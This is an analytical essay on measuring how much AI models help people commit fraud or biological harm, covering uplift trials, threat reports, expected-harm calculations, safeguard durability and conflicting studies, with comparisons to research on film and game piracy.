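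AI developers publish threat reports about accounts they have caught misusing their models. These reports describe real offenders, which trials cannot, and can reveal uses that nobody had thought to test. But they are weak evidence of what would have happened without the model. The developer seldom learns whether an attack succeeded, and usually cannot see what other tools or sources the person was using or whom they knew who might have helped.

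The cases are also a selection, because developers detect only some of the accounts that misuse their models and choose which of those to describe. A company may prefer cases in which it stopped the offender early or the model added little. If it wants to show how powerful its model is, or how good its monitoring is, it may prefer more dramatic ones. Counting cases from year to year is a poor way to measure uplift, because better detection would look like more misuse.

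A developer's reports would be more useful if they covered what offenders did before using the model and after losing access to it. Suppose a gang sent 1,000 phishing messages a day on its own, 3,000 with the model and 2,500 after the developer closed its account. The model may have helped the gang grow, but closing the account prevented only about 500 messages a day, perhaps because the gang had found another model or kept its old templates. Email providers could supply these counts, so the developer would not have to rely on what the gang said.

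One gang's case is weak evidence, since the gang might have grown anyway. But a developer could estimate how often offenders carry on after losing their accounts if it had these figures for every account it closed in a year, including those it left out of its report.

### Questions worth asking

Most of these questions need a trial with a control arm, but the last is for investigators interviewing offenders. Each question is about something specific, and its answer can be checked without relying on the respondent's word.

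| Question | When to ask | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools or people would you use for this task without the model? | Before assigning people to arms | Logs of what the control arm uses |
| If the model went offline now, what would you do next? | At random moments during the task | Pause access for a random half and watch |
| Did you already know what the model just told you? | Straight after an answer | A knowledge test from before the trial |
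| What was your chance of finishing by the deadline without the model? | At the end | The control arm's success rate |
| Where did the model mislead you? | At the end | Experts' review of the transcripts |
| Did you use AI when you were not supposed to? | At the end, with an amnesty | Device records, counting missing answers as unknown |
| How did you do this before you had the model? | In interviews with offenders | Dated messages, payments and accounts |

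Pausing access is the most informative of these checks. Suppose 100 participants say they would find the next step with a search engine, and the researcher then cuts off the model for an hour for 50 of them. If only 20 of those 50 find the step, far fewer people could replace the model than said they could. The other 50 keep access, which shows how many people complete the step in an hour with the model. Participants should not know in advance when a pause might come, or they may save up answers.

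## Go from success at a task to harm in the world

An uplift trial measures how often people succeed at a task. Harm also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does:

> expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate what a model adds, an analyst calculates this with and without the model, then subtracts. A trial with a control arm provides both values of the middle term, but only for the steps it covers and only as an average over its participants. It doesn't measure the number of attempts people would otherwise make, because the researchers set that number. Active Site's participants, for example, spent eight weeks in a laboratory because they were recruited and paid.

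### A modest uplift and more attempts

Suppose a trial finds that a model raises the success rate for a shopping scam from 10% to 13%. Outside the trial, the model also makes the scam less work, so 1,500 people a year try it instead of 1,000.

| | Without the model | With the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who try | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 13% | 1.3 |
| Damage per success | £2,000 | £2,000 | 1.0 |
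| Expected harm | £200,000 | £390,000 | 1.95 |

Harm nearly doubles even though the trial's risk ratio is only 1.3, because the ratios multiply. If the model also helped each fraudster steal 20% more, harm would rise to 2.34 times its baseline.

A change in the number of attempts affects how large an uplift researchers should look for. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning a trial around the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. If the concern is a fivefold rise in harm, and attempts would double, a 2.5-fold rise in the success rate is enough. A trial designed to detect only a fivefold rise in the success rate could easily miss it.

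Attempts can also rise without any new fraudsters. Someone who writes 20 scam messages a day by hand might send 20,000 with an automated system, and a trial that gives each participant one task and one deadline will not measure this increase.

### People who would never have tried

In the example, the model adds 95 frauds a year. The 1,000 people who would have tried anyway commit 30 of them, and the 500 newcomers commit the other 65. About two thirds of the added harm therefore comes from people whom no control arm represents, because they would not have attempted the task without the model.

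These newcomers resemble people who pirate things they would never have bought. *The Dual Impact of Movie Piracy on Box-Office Revenue* (Ma, Montgomery and Smith, 2016) reports in its literature review that Bai and Waldfogel found a displacement rate of about 0.14 for films pirated by Chinese students. An economist therefore rightly leaves about 86 of every 100 pirated films out of the losses. But an analyst who left out the 500 new fraudsters because they would not otherwise have committed fraud would omit most of the harm the model caused.

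Using the would-have-succeeded-anyway share produces an error for the same reason. If the model never causes anyone to fail, that share is 10 ÷ 13, or 77%, in the trial. Applying it to all 195 frauds committed with the model gives 45 added frauds, fewer than half the true number, because the 77% is correct only for people who would have tried anyway. The share is zero for newcomers, who would not have tried without the model.

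Newcomers will often be less capable than people who were already committing fraud. If only 5% of them succeed, they commit 25 frauds instead of 65, and the overall success rate is 155 ÷ 1,500, or 10.3%. Comparing success rates before and after the release would show almost no change, even though the number of frauds had risen by 55%.

Some newcomers will have moved from another crime. If 200 of the 500 used to sell fake concert tickets by hand, the analyst should subtract the ticket frauds they no longer commit.

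People decide whether to attempt a crime based on what they believe about a model, and those beliefs may be wrong. For example, participants in the internet arm of Active Site's trial became more convinced during the trial that AI was useful, although it detected no uplift on the main outcome. If publicity about a dangerous model persuades 50% more people to attempt a crime, and the newcomers are as capable as the rest, successful crimes rise by 50% even if the model doesn't help them at all and a trial correctly finds no uplift.

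Researchers could measure part of this effect by offering volunteers a choice between a guaranteed £20 and £100 for completing a difficult but harmless task, and telling a random half that they could use AI. If 30% of those without AI and 45% of those with it chose the task, attempts would have risen by half. The experiment would show how much people respond when a task looks easier, but not how many are held back by conscience or fear of prison, so the figure should not go into the formula unadjusted.

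### Steps outside the trial

A large uplift on one step may add little harm if people usually fail at another. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 fraudsters can persuade a customer to pay a fake shop, and that a model raises this to 400. If only 5% of those who get paid can withdraw the money before the bank freezes it, completed frauds rise from 10 to 20. The ratio of 2 from a trial of the persuasion step is still right, but counting the 200 additional payments as frauds would overstate the added harm twentyfold.

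Even the ratio may change from one step to the next, since people who needed the model to get past the first step may be worse than the others at the second. If 1% of them withdraw the money instead of 5%, the total rises only from 10 to 12. In Active Site's trial, the AI arm had higher success rates on two of the three central tasks, but slightly fewer of its members completed all three.

A step with a fixed capacity can eliminate a model's effect on harm. Suppose every fraud requires a "money mule", someone who lets criminals move money through their bank account, and only 150 mules' accounts are available. If the model raises the number of paying customers from 200 to 400, the fraudsters still complete only 150 frauds unless it also helps them recruit more mules.

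The untested step can also make a trial's result too low. If the model raised the chance of withdrawing the money from 5% to 10%, completed frauds would quadruple from 10 to 40, but a trial of the first step would still show only a doubling.

Researchers reporting a trial should therefore list the steps it leaves out and note, for each one, whether the model might help and what else limits it. For steps that nobody can test safely, they have to use a substitute task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether performance on a substitute predicts performance on similar tasks, and suggest that a useful substitute should explain at least 25% of the variation in new data. That is a low bar, since it leaves up to three quarters of the variation unexplained. The check also compares the substitute only with other tasks that are safe to run.

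### Films that gained and films that lost

Averages are a separate problem. Piracy research has several examples of one event helping some products and hurting others.

The closure of Megaupload seems to have raised large studios' digital sales. *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) examines its effect on cinemas, using weekend revenues for 308 films in 14 countries. Archived pages from a site that linked to pirated films showed which films had been available through Megaupload. After the closure, revenues of those films fell by about two thirds relative to the others, although the effect was significant only at the 10% level.

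The closure's effect varied widely around this average, depending on how many screens a film opened on. The last column below combines the published coefficients to give the effect for each group.

| Films | Effect compared with medium releases | 90% range | Effect of the closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widest tenth of releases | +273% | +47% to +843% | +82% |
| Medium releases | – | – | −51% |
| Narrowest tenth of releases | −85% | −98% to −4% | −93% |

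Peukert and colleagues suggest that people who pirate a film tell others about it. A blockbuster has an advertising budget and hardly needs this word of mouth, so it gains when piracy becomes harder. A small film may lose more from the drop in word of mouth than it gains from former pirates who start paying.

The direction of the estimated effects is plausible, but their sizes are not. It is hard to believe that small films owed 93% of their cinema revenue to one piracy site. Only about 5% of the observations come from after the closure, and fewer than 150 of those are for films that had not been on Megaupload, so a few long-running films could have a large influence on the results. Peukert and colleagues prefer the estimate closest to zero in each range, a 47% gain and a 4% loss.

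Ackermann, Bradley and Cameron (2025), in *Avengers assemble! When digital piracy increases box office demand*, divided films differently, into "spectacle" films, which gain most from a big screen, and "story" films, such as romantic comedies. They compared American cinema revenue before and after a high-quality copy appeared on The Pirate Bay, treating the date as close to random. TorrentFreak's *Online Piracy Can Boost Box Office Revenue, Study Suggests* reports that a high-quality copy raised weekly revenue by 24.4% for spectacle films and lowered it by 26.6% for story films. It also reports that low-quality copies reduced revenue by about 24% across all genres.

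The explanation is that watching on a laptop can replace the cinema for a comedy but not for a Marvel film, so a pirated copy of a Marvel film works as an advertisement. However, a poor copy may often have been circulating already. If so, the 24.4% measures the effect of a better copy rather than of piracy as a whole. Similarly, a trial that compares a new AI model with the developer's previous one measures only the effect of the upgrade.

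These two studies point to different effects of piracy on big films. Peukert and colleagues list *X-Men: First Class* among the wide releases, which gained when piracy became harder. SMU's *Spectacular* (2024), a university article about the Ackermann study, gives the X-Men films as an example of spectacle, which gains when piracy becomes easier. The studies do not strictly contradict each other, because a film can be both a wide release and a spectacle, but a studio could not rely on either to decide how hard to protect its next X-Men film.

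Ackermann and colleagues also changed how they grouped films during their research. Their 2020 draft, *The Pirate Bay & Box Office Buccaneers*, divided films by genre and budget. A good pirated copy reduced revenue by 16% on average and by 21% for comedies, but increased it by 34% for horror films. High-budget films lost revenue and low-budget ones gained, which is hard to reconcile with the later finding about spectacle. Uplift researchers can avoid changing their groups partway through a study by registering them in advance.

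Ma, Montgomery and colleagues (2014) give a reason not to make too much of the films that gain. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Pre-Release Movie Piracy*, they found that a leak before release cut a film's cinema revenue by 19% compared with piracy that starts after release. A film that would have earned $100 million with piracy only after release therefore earns $81 million with a leak.

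Their 2016 paper separates the sales lost to piracy from the free publicity it brings. It estimates that American cinema revenue from wide releases in 2006–2008 would have been 15% higher without piracy during the films' cinema runs. Without pirates' word of mouth, revenue would have been only 1.5% lower. Fewer than 3% of the films could have earned more with a leak before release than with piracy starting at release, and every film would have earned more with no piracy.

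That result depends on a model in which each person watches a film once, either in a cinema or as a pirated copy. The model therefore rules out the behaviour Ackermann and colleagues propose, in which someone watches a pirated copy and then buys a ticket. The 1.5% is an estimate of the value of pirates' recommendations, and the value of previews could be larger.

### Novices and experts

For AI misuse, the analyst can calculate attempts × success × damage for each kind of person and add up the results, rather than rely on a single average. In this invented example, 900 novices and 100 experts attempt a cybercrime.

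| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the model | 1% | 30% |
| Success with the model | 2% | 42% |
| Risk ratio | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Extra successes | 9 | 12 |
| Damage per success | £1,000 | £10,000 |
| Added harm | £9,000 | £120,000 |

A trial of novices would show a higher ratio than a trial of experts, but experts cause 93% of the added harm. If a trial recruited both groups in their true proportions, the combined success rate would rise from 3.9% to 6.0%, a ratio of 1.5, but that result alone would not show that a tenth of the people caused nearly all the added harm.

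Peukert and colleagues' average gives every observation equal weight, so small earners dominate it, even though a few large films bring in most of the money. The median weekend revenue was $42,080, while the mean was $623,132. The average film could therefore lose revenue while the industry as a whole gained.

A model could even help experts and hinder novices. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask again, while a novice may follow it and fail. A trial with equal numbers of each might then find no effect. The distinction between spectacle and story films suggests that it is better to group people by what they lack than by years of training. A model may help a biologist who does not know a particular technique, but do little for a novice who has read about every technique and never handled a pipette.

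Some differences between groups matter little for the total. The few exceptional films that Ma and colleagues found hardly affect the industry's losses. Similarly, if a model misleads some novices who would have done little damage anyway, the developer should mention it, but should not treat it as similar in size to the help the model gives to experts.

### What a temporary safeguard is worth

The harm from piracy also depends on when it starts, because computer games earn most of their money soon after release. Many publishers use copy protection called Denuvo, which pirates often break eventually. William Volckmann studied 86 games released with Denuvo between September 2014 and the end of 2022. According to heise online's *Games*, he found nothing about a game, such as its price or user ratings, that predicted how soon pirates would break the protection. He could therefore treat the timing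 as close to random and compare games that lost their protection early with those that kept it.

Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a game lost 20% of its revenue if pirates broke its protection in the first week, 5% if they took six weeks, and close to nothing after 12 weeks. For a game that would have earned $10 million, protection that lasts until the sixth week instead of failing in the first is worth $1.5 million, and lasting until the twelfth is worth about $0.5 million more. Volckmann had to estimate sales from user reviews and player counts, so the figures would be wrong if piracy changed how many buyers wrote reviews.

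The calculation carries over to AI safeguards:

> value of a safeguard = harm if it fails at once − harm if it fails later

The curve for harm may not have the same shape as the curve for task success. Suppose a new model is six months ahead of the best open-weight model, and without safeguards it would lead to 210 extra frauds in that time. Suppose also that its safeguards hold for three months and then fail completely.

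| Extra frauds each month without safeguards | Prevented in the first three months |
|---|---|
| 60, 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 (falling, like game sales) | 150 (71%) |
| 35 every month | 105 (50%) |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 (rising) | 60 (29%) |

Misuse probably rises at first, as people find out what a model can do, and the number of frauds the safeguards prevent depends on why it rises. If fraudsters need practice with the model itself, they cannot start practising until the safeguards fail. There would then be 10, 20 and 30 frauds in the last three months instead of 40, 50 and 60, and the safeguards would have prevented 150 after all. If fraudsters learn elsewhere, they will be ready on the day the safeguards fail, and the safeguards will have prevented only 60.

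Volckmann's method would be harder to copy than the formula. He had 86 games, with a fairly clear date when each one's protection failed and an estimate of its sales. A developer has a handful of models, whose safeguards can fail for some requests and some users while holding for others. The developer may repair a weakness within days, and the people who find one may keep it to themselves. The resulting harm is also much harder to see than lost sales. To help later researchers, a developer could at least record when outsiders defeated each safeguard, how completely, and how long the repair took.

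Big game publishers often remove Denuvo some months after launch, as TechSpot reports, because players dislike it and it has little left to protect. AI safeguards also frustrate users, since they sometimes block legitimate requests. A developer might reasonably relax safeguards against common frauds once an open-weight model offers the same help. The publishers' reasoning fails for catastrophes, because an attack in the model's second year would be just as bad as one in its first week.

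### From a trial result to the risk of an outbreak

Nobody can observe how an uplift in laboratory skills changes the risk of a catastrophe, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to judge it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents' median predictions for the Active Site trial were too high for both the internet arm (12%) and the AI arm (27%).

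The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest away, at 30% and 40%, although their figures imply the smallest proportional uplift. The groups were small, so these differences could be due to chance.

Respondents also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results: 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

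Parry and colleagues then asked what respondents would think if a repeat of the trial with newer models gave different results.

| Novices who complete the central tasks with AI | Median probability of an outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

In the case where 25% of the AI arm succeed, only 5% of the internet arm do, so AI makes success five times as likely. Respondents thought the risk of an outbreak would roughly double in that case.

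The three medians lie close to a straight line that starts at 0.2% and rises by 0.02 percentage points for each additional 1% of novices who succeed. One interpretation is that 0.2 points of the risk come from things that novices' success does not affect, such as laboratory accidents, which the survey counts as "human-caused". The remaining risk would then rise fivefold, from 0.1 points to 0.5, so the medians don't necessarily show that most of an uplift is lost between the laboratory and the world. This interpretation is uncertain because medians taken across many people need not match what any one of them believes.

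The conversion also describes what people would infer from a trial, which is different from what the uplift would cause. Someone who learns that a quarter of novices succeed with AI will also conclude that the models are better than expected, and probably that they help trained biologists too. Part of the doubling may come from these conclusions rather than from the uplift to novices.

Nobody can check these answers, which is the larger difficulty. When the respondents compared their trial forecasts with the results, they found that the forecasts had been too high. They will get no such correction for an event with a probability of 0.3%. Their first estimates also varied widely, with a quarter of respondents putting the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. If such an outbreak would kill 100,000 people, doubling the risk adds five expected deaths in 2028 at the lower figure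 and 1,000 at the higher one. Estimates were much closer together in the second survey, but respondents had seen one another's forecasts by then, so their agreement is poor evidence of accuracy.

A developer can reasonably use the survey as evidence that informed people would take a fivefold uplift seriously. But it should not multiply its own trial result by two fifths and publish the answer as a change in risk. If it needs a number for planning, it should check whether its decision would be the same at both ends of the full range of estimates.

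Respondents did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI has been improving on benchmarks faster than most forecasters' near-term expectations.

### Frauds can be counted, outbreaks cannot

For frequent harms, other data can fill in the terms that a trial leaves out, and then test the product.

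| | Fraud | Human-caused outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Scam messages in decoy mailboxes, payments that banks block | Rarely visible, apart from foiled plots |
| Chance of success | Trials, checked against bank records | Trials of some of the steps |
| Damage | Average recorded loss | Scenarios that differ by orders of magnitude |

The shopping-scam calculation predicted that frauds would rise by 95%. If banks found a rise of only 40% in places that got the model early, the analyst would know that at least one term was wrong. The analyst might then find from scam messages that attempts rose by 8% instead of 50%, which would explain the whole gap (1.08 × 1.3 ≈ 1.4), and could use the corrected value for the next model.

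Outbreaks are too rare to correct an estimate in this way. If the yearly risk of an outbreak is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 97%. If AI has raised the yearly risk to 0.7%, the chance is still 93%, so a decade without an outbreak would be weak evidence about whether AI had raised the risk. If an outbreak did occur, investigators would have to trace how it began to learn whether a model had contributed.

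For rare catastrophes, a developer should publish its estimate of each term separately, with a range and the evidence behind it. A single figure for expected harm would hide the fact that only one term is supported by a trial and the other two by opinion. Deciding in advance which trial result would stop a release matters most for these harms, because the developer cannot wait to learn from a count of outbreaks that its threshold was too high.

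## Judge estimates that disagree

Two studies of novices published in early 2026 seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues reported that AI made people 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology problems. In Active Site's laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that slightly fewer people completed the central tasks with AI than without it (a risk ratio of 0.79).

When two studies disagree, a reader should check whether they measured the same thing before deciding that either is wrong. Six comparisons cover most of the possible differences.

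| Compare | Computer-based problems | Laboratory trial | Could it explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Odds ratio for correct answers | Risk ratio for people who finished | Partly |
| Baseline | Internet without AI | Internet without AI | No |
| Population | 57 novices, some experienced at testing AI | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | A little |
| Task | Answering questions and writing code | Up to eight weeks of laboratory work | Probably most of it |
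| Date | Mid-2025 models | Mid-2025 models | No |
| Precision | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Partly |

### Put both results on the same scale

The published intervals can't be compared directly because they use different measures. The one that ends at 2.62 is for a risk ratio, and the one that runs from 2.63 to 6.87 is for an odds ratio. If 5% of answers are right without AI, those odds ratios correspond to risk ratios of about 2.4 to 5.3, so the two intervals overlap.

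Two studies can disagree even when their intervals overlap. By a rough calculation, if the true risk ratios were equal, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time, so the gap probably has another cause.

Ratios can also make similar gains look very different. In Zhang's study, accuracy more than tripled, from about 5% to 17%, a gain of 12 percentage points. On the laboratory trial's cell-culture task, the success rate rose by 13.5 points, but it started at 55.3%, so the risk ratio was only 1.25. Cell culture had the largest gain in points of any task in the trial, so it is not typical.

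The percentages also measure different things. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of answers that were right, while Hong and colleagues measured the share of people who finished a sequence of tasks. Someone who gets 17% of the questions right may be unable to complete any project that requires getting all of them right.

The baselines were nearly identical. Active Site gave people models without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. Zhang's participants who had AI used models with safeguards, although 89.6% of them gave no sign of difficulty with those safeguards. If the difference in safeguards mattered, it should have made the laboratory uplift larger.

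The participants differed more. Some of Zhang's participants had experience evaluating language models, which probably helped them. Judging by the number of people assigned to each problem, the ten participants without a scientific background also produced about 390 of the study's roughly 450 completed tasks. Each of the ten worked both with and without AI, so differences in ability largely cancel out, but ten people are a small sample for a claim about novices in general.

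The best remaining explanation is that the studies used different tasks. AI probably raised scores on written problems more than it raised success in the laboratory, so both studies could be right.

### What a null result rules out

A result of "no significant difference" means that chance alone could easily have produced the data, but it does not rule out a real effect. The laboratory trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62 includes a large reduction in success, no effect and a doubling of success.

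A trial this small would miss a doubling of the odds of success 64% of the time and a tripling 27% of the time, so a null result from it is weak evidence that there is no effect.

Suppose a developer believed before the trial that AI was equally likely to double the odds or to have no effect. The trial would find nothing significant 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if it had no effect. After a null result, the probability of a doubling is:

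> 64 ÷ (64 + 95) ≈ 40%

The developer's probability has moved only from 50% to 40%. For a tripling, it would fall to 22%. Using the actual counts (4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without), rather than only the fact that the result was null, lowers these figures to roughly 30% and 13%.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result of its trial "gives us some confidence there was not a large effect". That is reasonable if "large" means a tripling, but the result would be a poor basis for dismissing a doubling.

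Researchers can show that uplift is small only if they choose a limit before the trial and the whole interval then falls below it. The limit here is a risk ratio of 2, and all the intervals except Active Site's are invented.

| 95% interval | Significant uplift? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.3 | No | Any uplift is below the limit |
| 1.2 to 1.7 | Yes | Uplift is real but below the limit |
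| 0.24 to 2.62 (Active Site) | No | The trial cannot tell |
| 2.3 to 5.1 | Yes | Uplift is above the limit |

A release decision based on statistical significance would treat the narrow interval of 0.8 to 1.3 and Active Site's wide one alike. If the true success rate were 6.6% with or without AI, a trial would need about 460 people per arm to have an 80% chance of showing that the risk ratio was below 2.

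### Was hands-on skill the barrier?

One explanation for the laboratory result is that a chatbot cannot supply hands-on skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, tested this explanation using participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on a planning step in the cloning task that people could complete entirely on a computer.

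Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials. In the original coding, 56 of those 60 were counted as getting the planning step right, but only 12 people finished the task, so it seemed that most knew what to do but failed at the lab work.

The original coding gave credit to anyone whose request included the right materials, even if it also included several wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt, and found that only 33 had got the step right. Four of those 33 then used an unsuitable method, which left 29 who could have succeeded.

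| People in the AI arm who requested materials | Original coding | Recoded |
|---|---|---|
| Made a planning error | 4 | 31 |
| Planned correctly but did not finish | 44 | 17 |
| Finished | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who planned correctly | 21% | 41% |

Under the original coding, 44 of the 48 people who failed had planned correctly. After recoding, only 17 had, which seriously weakens the claim that hands-on skill was the main barrier.

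It does not show that hands-on skill was unimportant. Most of those who planned correctly still failed, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who planned incorrectly might have failed at the bench even with a good plan. Using the last attempt can also misclassify failures. Someone who chose correctly, made a mistake in the laboratory and then switched to a wrong choice would count as a planning failure, although the first problem was poor technique.

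The recoding doesn't affect the comparison between the arms, in which 12 of 77 people finished the cloning task with AI and 14 of 76 finished it without, but it does change the forecast for newer models. Improved written advice would help little if people failed mainly at the hands-on lab work, whereas better models should produce more uplift if people failed because the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes.

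If all 60 people had planned correctly and 41% had finished, about 25 would have succeeded. That is 32% of the AI arm, compared with 18% of the internet arm. The estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well were probably better at laboratory work too.

The recoding also complicates the comparison with Zhang's study, since people in the laboratory trial were also failing at a computer-based problem. Part of the reason may be that novices get worse results from a model than it is capable of. On Zhang's molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 0.49, while novices with AI averaged 0.25. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much less well than newer models did.

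SecureBio was not independent, because its staff had helped with the Active Site trial and co-written Zhang's study. Mak, who worked on the reanalysis, also co-wrote *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), which appeared nine days earlier and warned against relying on laboratory inexperience for security. None of this makes the recoding wrong, but it is a good reason to have a second team code the notebooks without knowing who finished.

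### OpenAI, Gary Marcus and the threshold

An earlier dispute, now of historical interest, was about how strong evidence of uplift should have to be. Generative AI for Curious People's *Uplift* describes an experiment that OpenAI published in January 2024. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 biology students wrote plans for a biological attack. All had the internet, and half also had a version of GPT-4 that would answer dangerous questions.

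On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts scored 0.88 points higher with GPT-4, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference met OpenAI's standard for statistical significance, and the company concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, looked at the same data and focused on one part of the exercise, in which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded, compared with one of the 25 without it. He found this alarming because even one team building a pathogen as deadly as COVID would be a "really, really big deal".

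OpenAI had tightened its significance threshold because it had made many comparisons. A researcher who makes ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by ten brings that chance back to about 5%, but it also makes real effects much easier to miss.

Marcus's comparison would not pass even the ordinary threshold for statistical significance. If GPT-4 had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large in its favour about 17% of the time. Marcus also chose this comparison after the results were known. The 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from roughly 0.5 to 33.

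That interval is too wide to show either that the uplift was fourfold or that any uplift was mild. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 16%, OpenAI would have needed almost 100 experts in each group, about four times as many as it had.

A strict threshold limits false alarms, but Marcus was worried about missing a real danger. A developer has to decide before the trial how much of each risk to accept. If missing a real uplift would be far worse than delaying a harmless model, a threshold designed to prevent false alarms is the wrong one for the release decision. Reducing both risks at once requires a larger or more precise study.

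### What a tally of piracy studies shows

Piracy economists have had much longer to deal with conflicting results, and have often done so by counting studies. *The Truth About Piracy* (Danaher, Smith and Telang) found that 22 of 25 peer-reviewed studies reported harm to legal sales. *Do Copyright Professors Pay Attention To Economists?* (Hughes and Smith, 2024) counted 34 studies published between 2003 and 2020, of which 29 found harm.

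The counts are not independent, since Michael Smith worked on both and the longer list builds on the earlier work. Six of the 25 studies also had at least one of the three reviewers as a co-author, and five of those six found harm. Without them, 17 of the remaining 19 studies found harm, so the majority does not depend on the reviewers' own papers.

A bigger weakness is that the studies measured different things. One of the 22 "harm" papers, on NBC's departure from iTunes, is listed as finding a rise in piracy, not a fall in sales. Another found that piracy reduced French students' purchases and rentals of videos but had no detectable effect on their cinema visits, yet it is counted as a single finding of harm.

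Reviewers can even disagree about whether the same paper found harm. Danaher and colleagues list a 2007 study by Bhattacharjee and others among those finding harm, because it found that file-sharing shortened the time many albums spent in the charts. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf list it among the studies that found little or no displacement.

Counting significant results can also give the wrong answer when studies are small. Suppose ten research teams each repeat the Active Site trial with a model that doubles the odds of success. Each trial would have 36% power, so we would expect only three or four to find a significant uplift. A reviewer who counted significant results would report that most studies found no uplift, although combining the data from all ten would probably reveal it.

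#### Selective publication

Journals may prefer studies that find an effect, and researchers may not write up the rest. This alone is unlikely to explain why most piracy studies find harm. If piracy had no effect, about 2.5% of sound studies would find significant harm by chance. Producing 29 such results would take about 1,160 studies, nearly all of them unpublished. A flaw shared by many studies is a more plausible threat, because counting studies doesn't remove it.

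Selective publication can still exaggerate the size of a real effect. Suppose the true displacement rate is 0.1 and each study has a standard error of 0.1. Only estimates above about 0.2 are significant, and those average about 0.25. A reader who saw only the significant studies would think the displacement rate was about two and a half times as large as it is.

The most important uplift studies may be the unpublished ones. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, nine were public, four were under review, and three were ones the researchers did not expect to publish because of security or commercial concerns. A developer might withhold a finding of large uplift because the details are dangerous or the result is embarrassing, which would make models look safer than they would if all the results were public. Withholding null results because they are dull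 would have the opposite effect.

#### Funding and closed data

Researchers on both sides of an argument can have financial ties. The recording industry's trade body paid Danaher to present the French HADOPI results, and Liebowitz's centre received money from record companies. Such ties can influence which questions researchers ask and which results they publicise, even if they do every calculation honestly. A tally doesn't show this, because it counts a study the same way whoever paid for it.

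The Active Site trial also has ties to AI developers, since its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models that Active Site tested. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. The team also registered its plans and published its analysis code, which makes it harder for anyone to influence the results unnoticed.

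Closed data are harder to work around. One study in the piracy tally estimates that copying cost a major studio film about $40 million, but it does not name the film, so outsiders cannot compare the estimate with the film's public box-office record. Outsiders face a similar problem with Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's paper, on the other side of the dispute, because its download logs are unpublished. Each paper still counts as one vote in the tally, the same as a study that anyone can check.

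### The study that lawyers cite

Hughes and Smith also examined which of the 34 studies legal scholars cite. Law reviews cited the five "no harm" studies 120 times and the 29 "harm" studies 99 times. In economics and other social sciences, 78% of citations went to the studies that found harm.

The difference comes almost entirely from one paper. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's study of German holidays received 110 of the 120 "no harm" citations in law reviews. Without it, about 91% of citations in both law reviews and the social sciences go to studies that found harm.

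Hughes and Smith suggest that legal authors tend to look for evidence in law reviews, so a paper that enters that literature early keeps being cited. The holiday study circulated from 2004, received wide press coverage, and had more than 50 legal citations before its formal publication in 2007. Justice Breyer cited it in a 2005 Supreme Court opinion on file-sharing. By contrast, legal authors had never cited 15 of the 29 studies that found harm.

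They also blame the habit of citing one study on each side in a footnote, which looks fair but misleads readers if the rest of the literature favors one side. Political preference may also play a part. One law article cited only the delayed European Commission study, as having found "little or no economic effect", although the study included a warning against that interpretation.

The same thing could happen in uplift research because the field is young. A writer can quote 0.79 to reassure readers or 4.16 to alarm them. Quoting both would look balanced, but readers still wouldn't know that the numbers come from different tasks and use different scales.

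### The doubters' reply

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf accept that most studies find some lost sales, but they dispute that piracy explains most of the music industry's decline. They put a typical displacement rate at about 20%, and argue that sales fell so far that other changes must have mattered a great deal.

They also question whether the 1990s are a fair starting point. American music revenue rose by about 75% in real terms during that decade, after almost no sustained growth in the previous two. Sales had also fallen by 30% to 40% in the late 1970s and early 1980s, long before file-sharing, as vinyl records lost popularity. People replacing their old records with CDs create a boom that ends once they finish.

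They also argue that some methods are less reliable than others. Studies that track downloads of particular albums tend to find little displacement, while surveys of individuals find much more. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf distrust the surveys because people may lie about illegal activity and many surveys leave out teenagers. They also doubt studies of new anti-piracy laws, since countries may pass such laws when copyright owners are unusually powerful.

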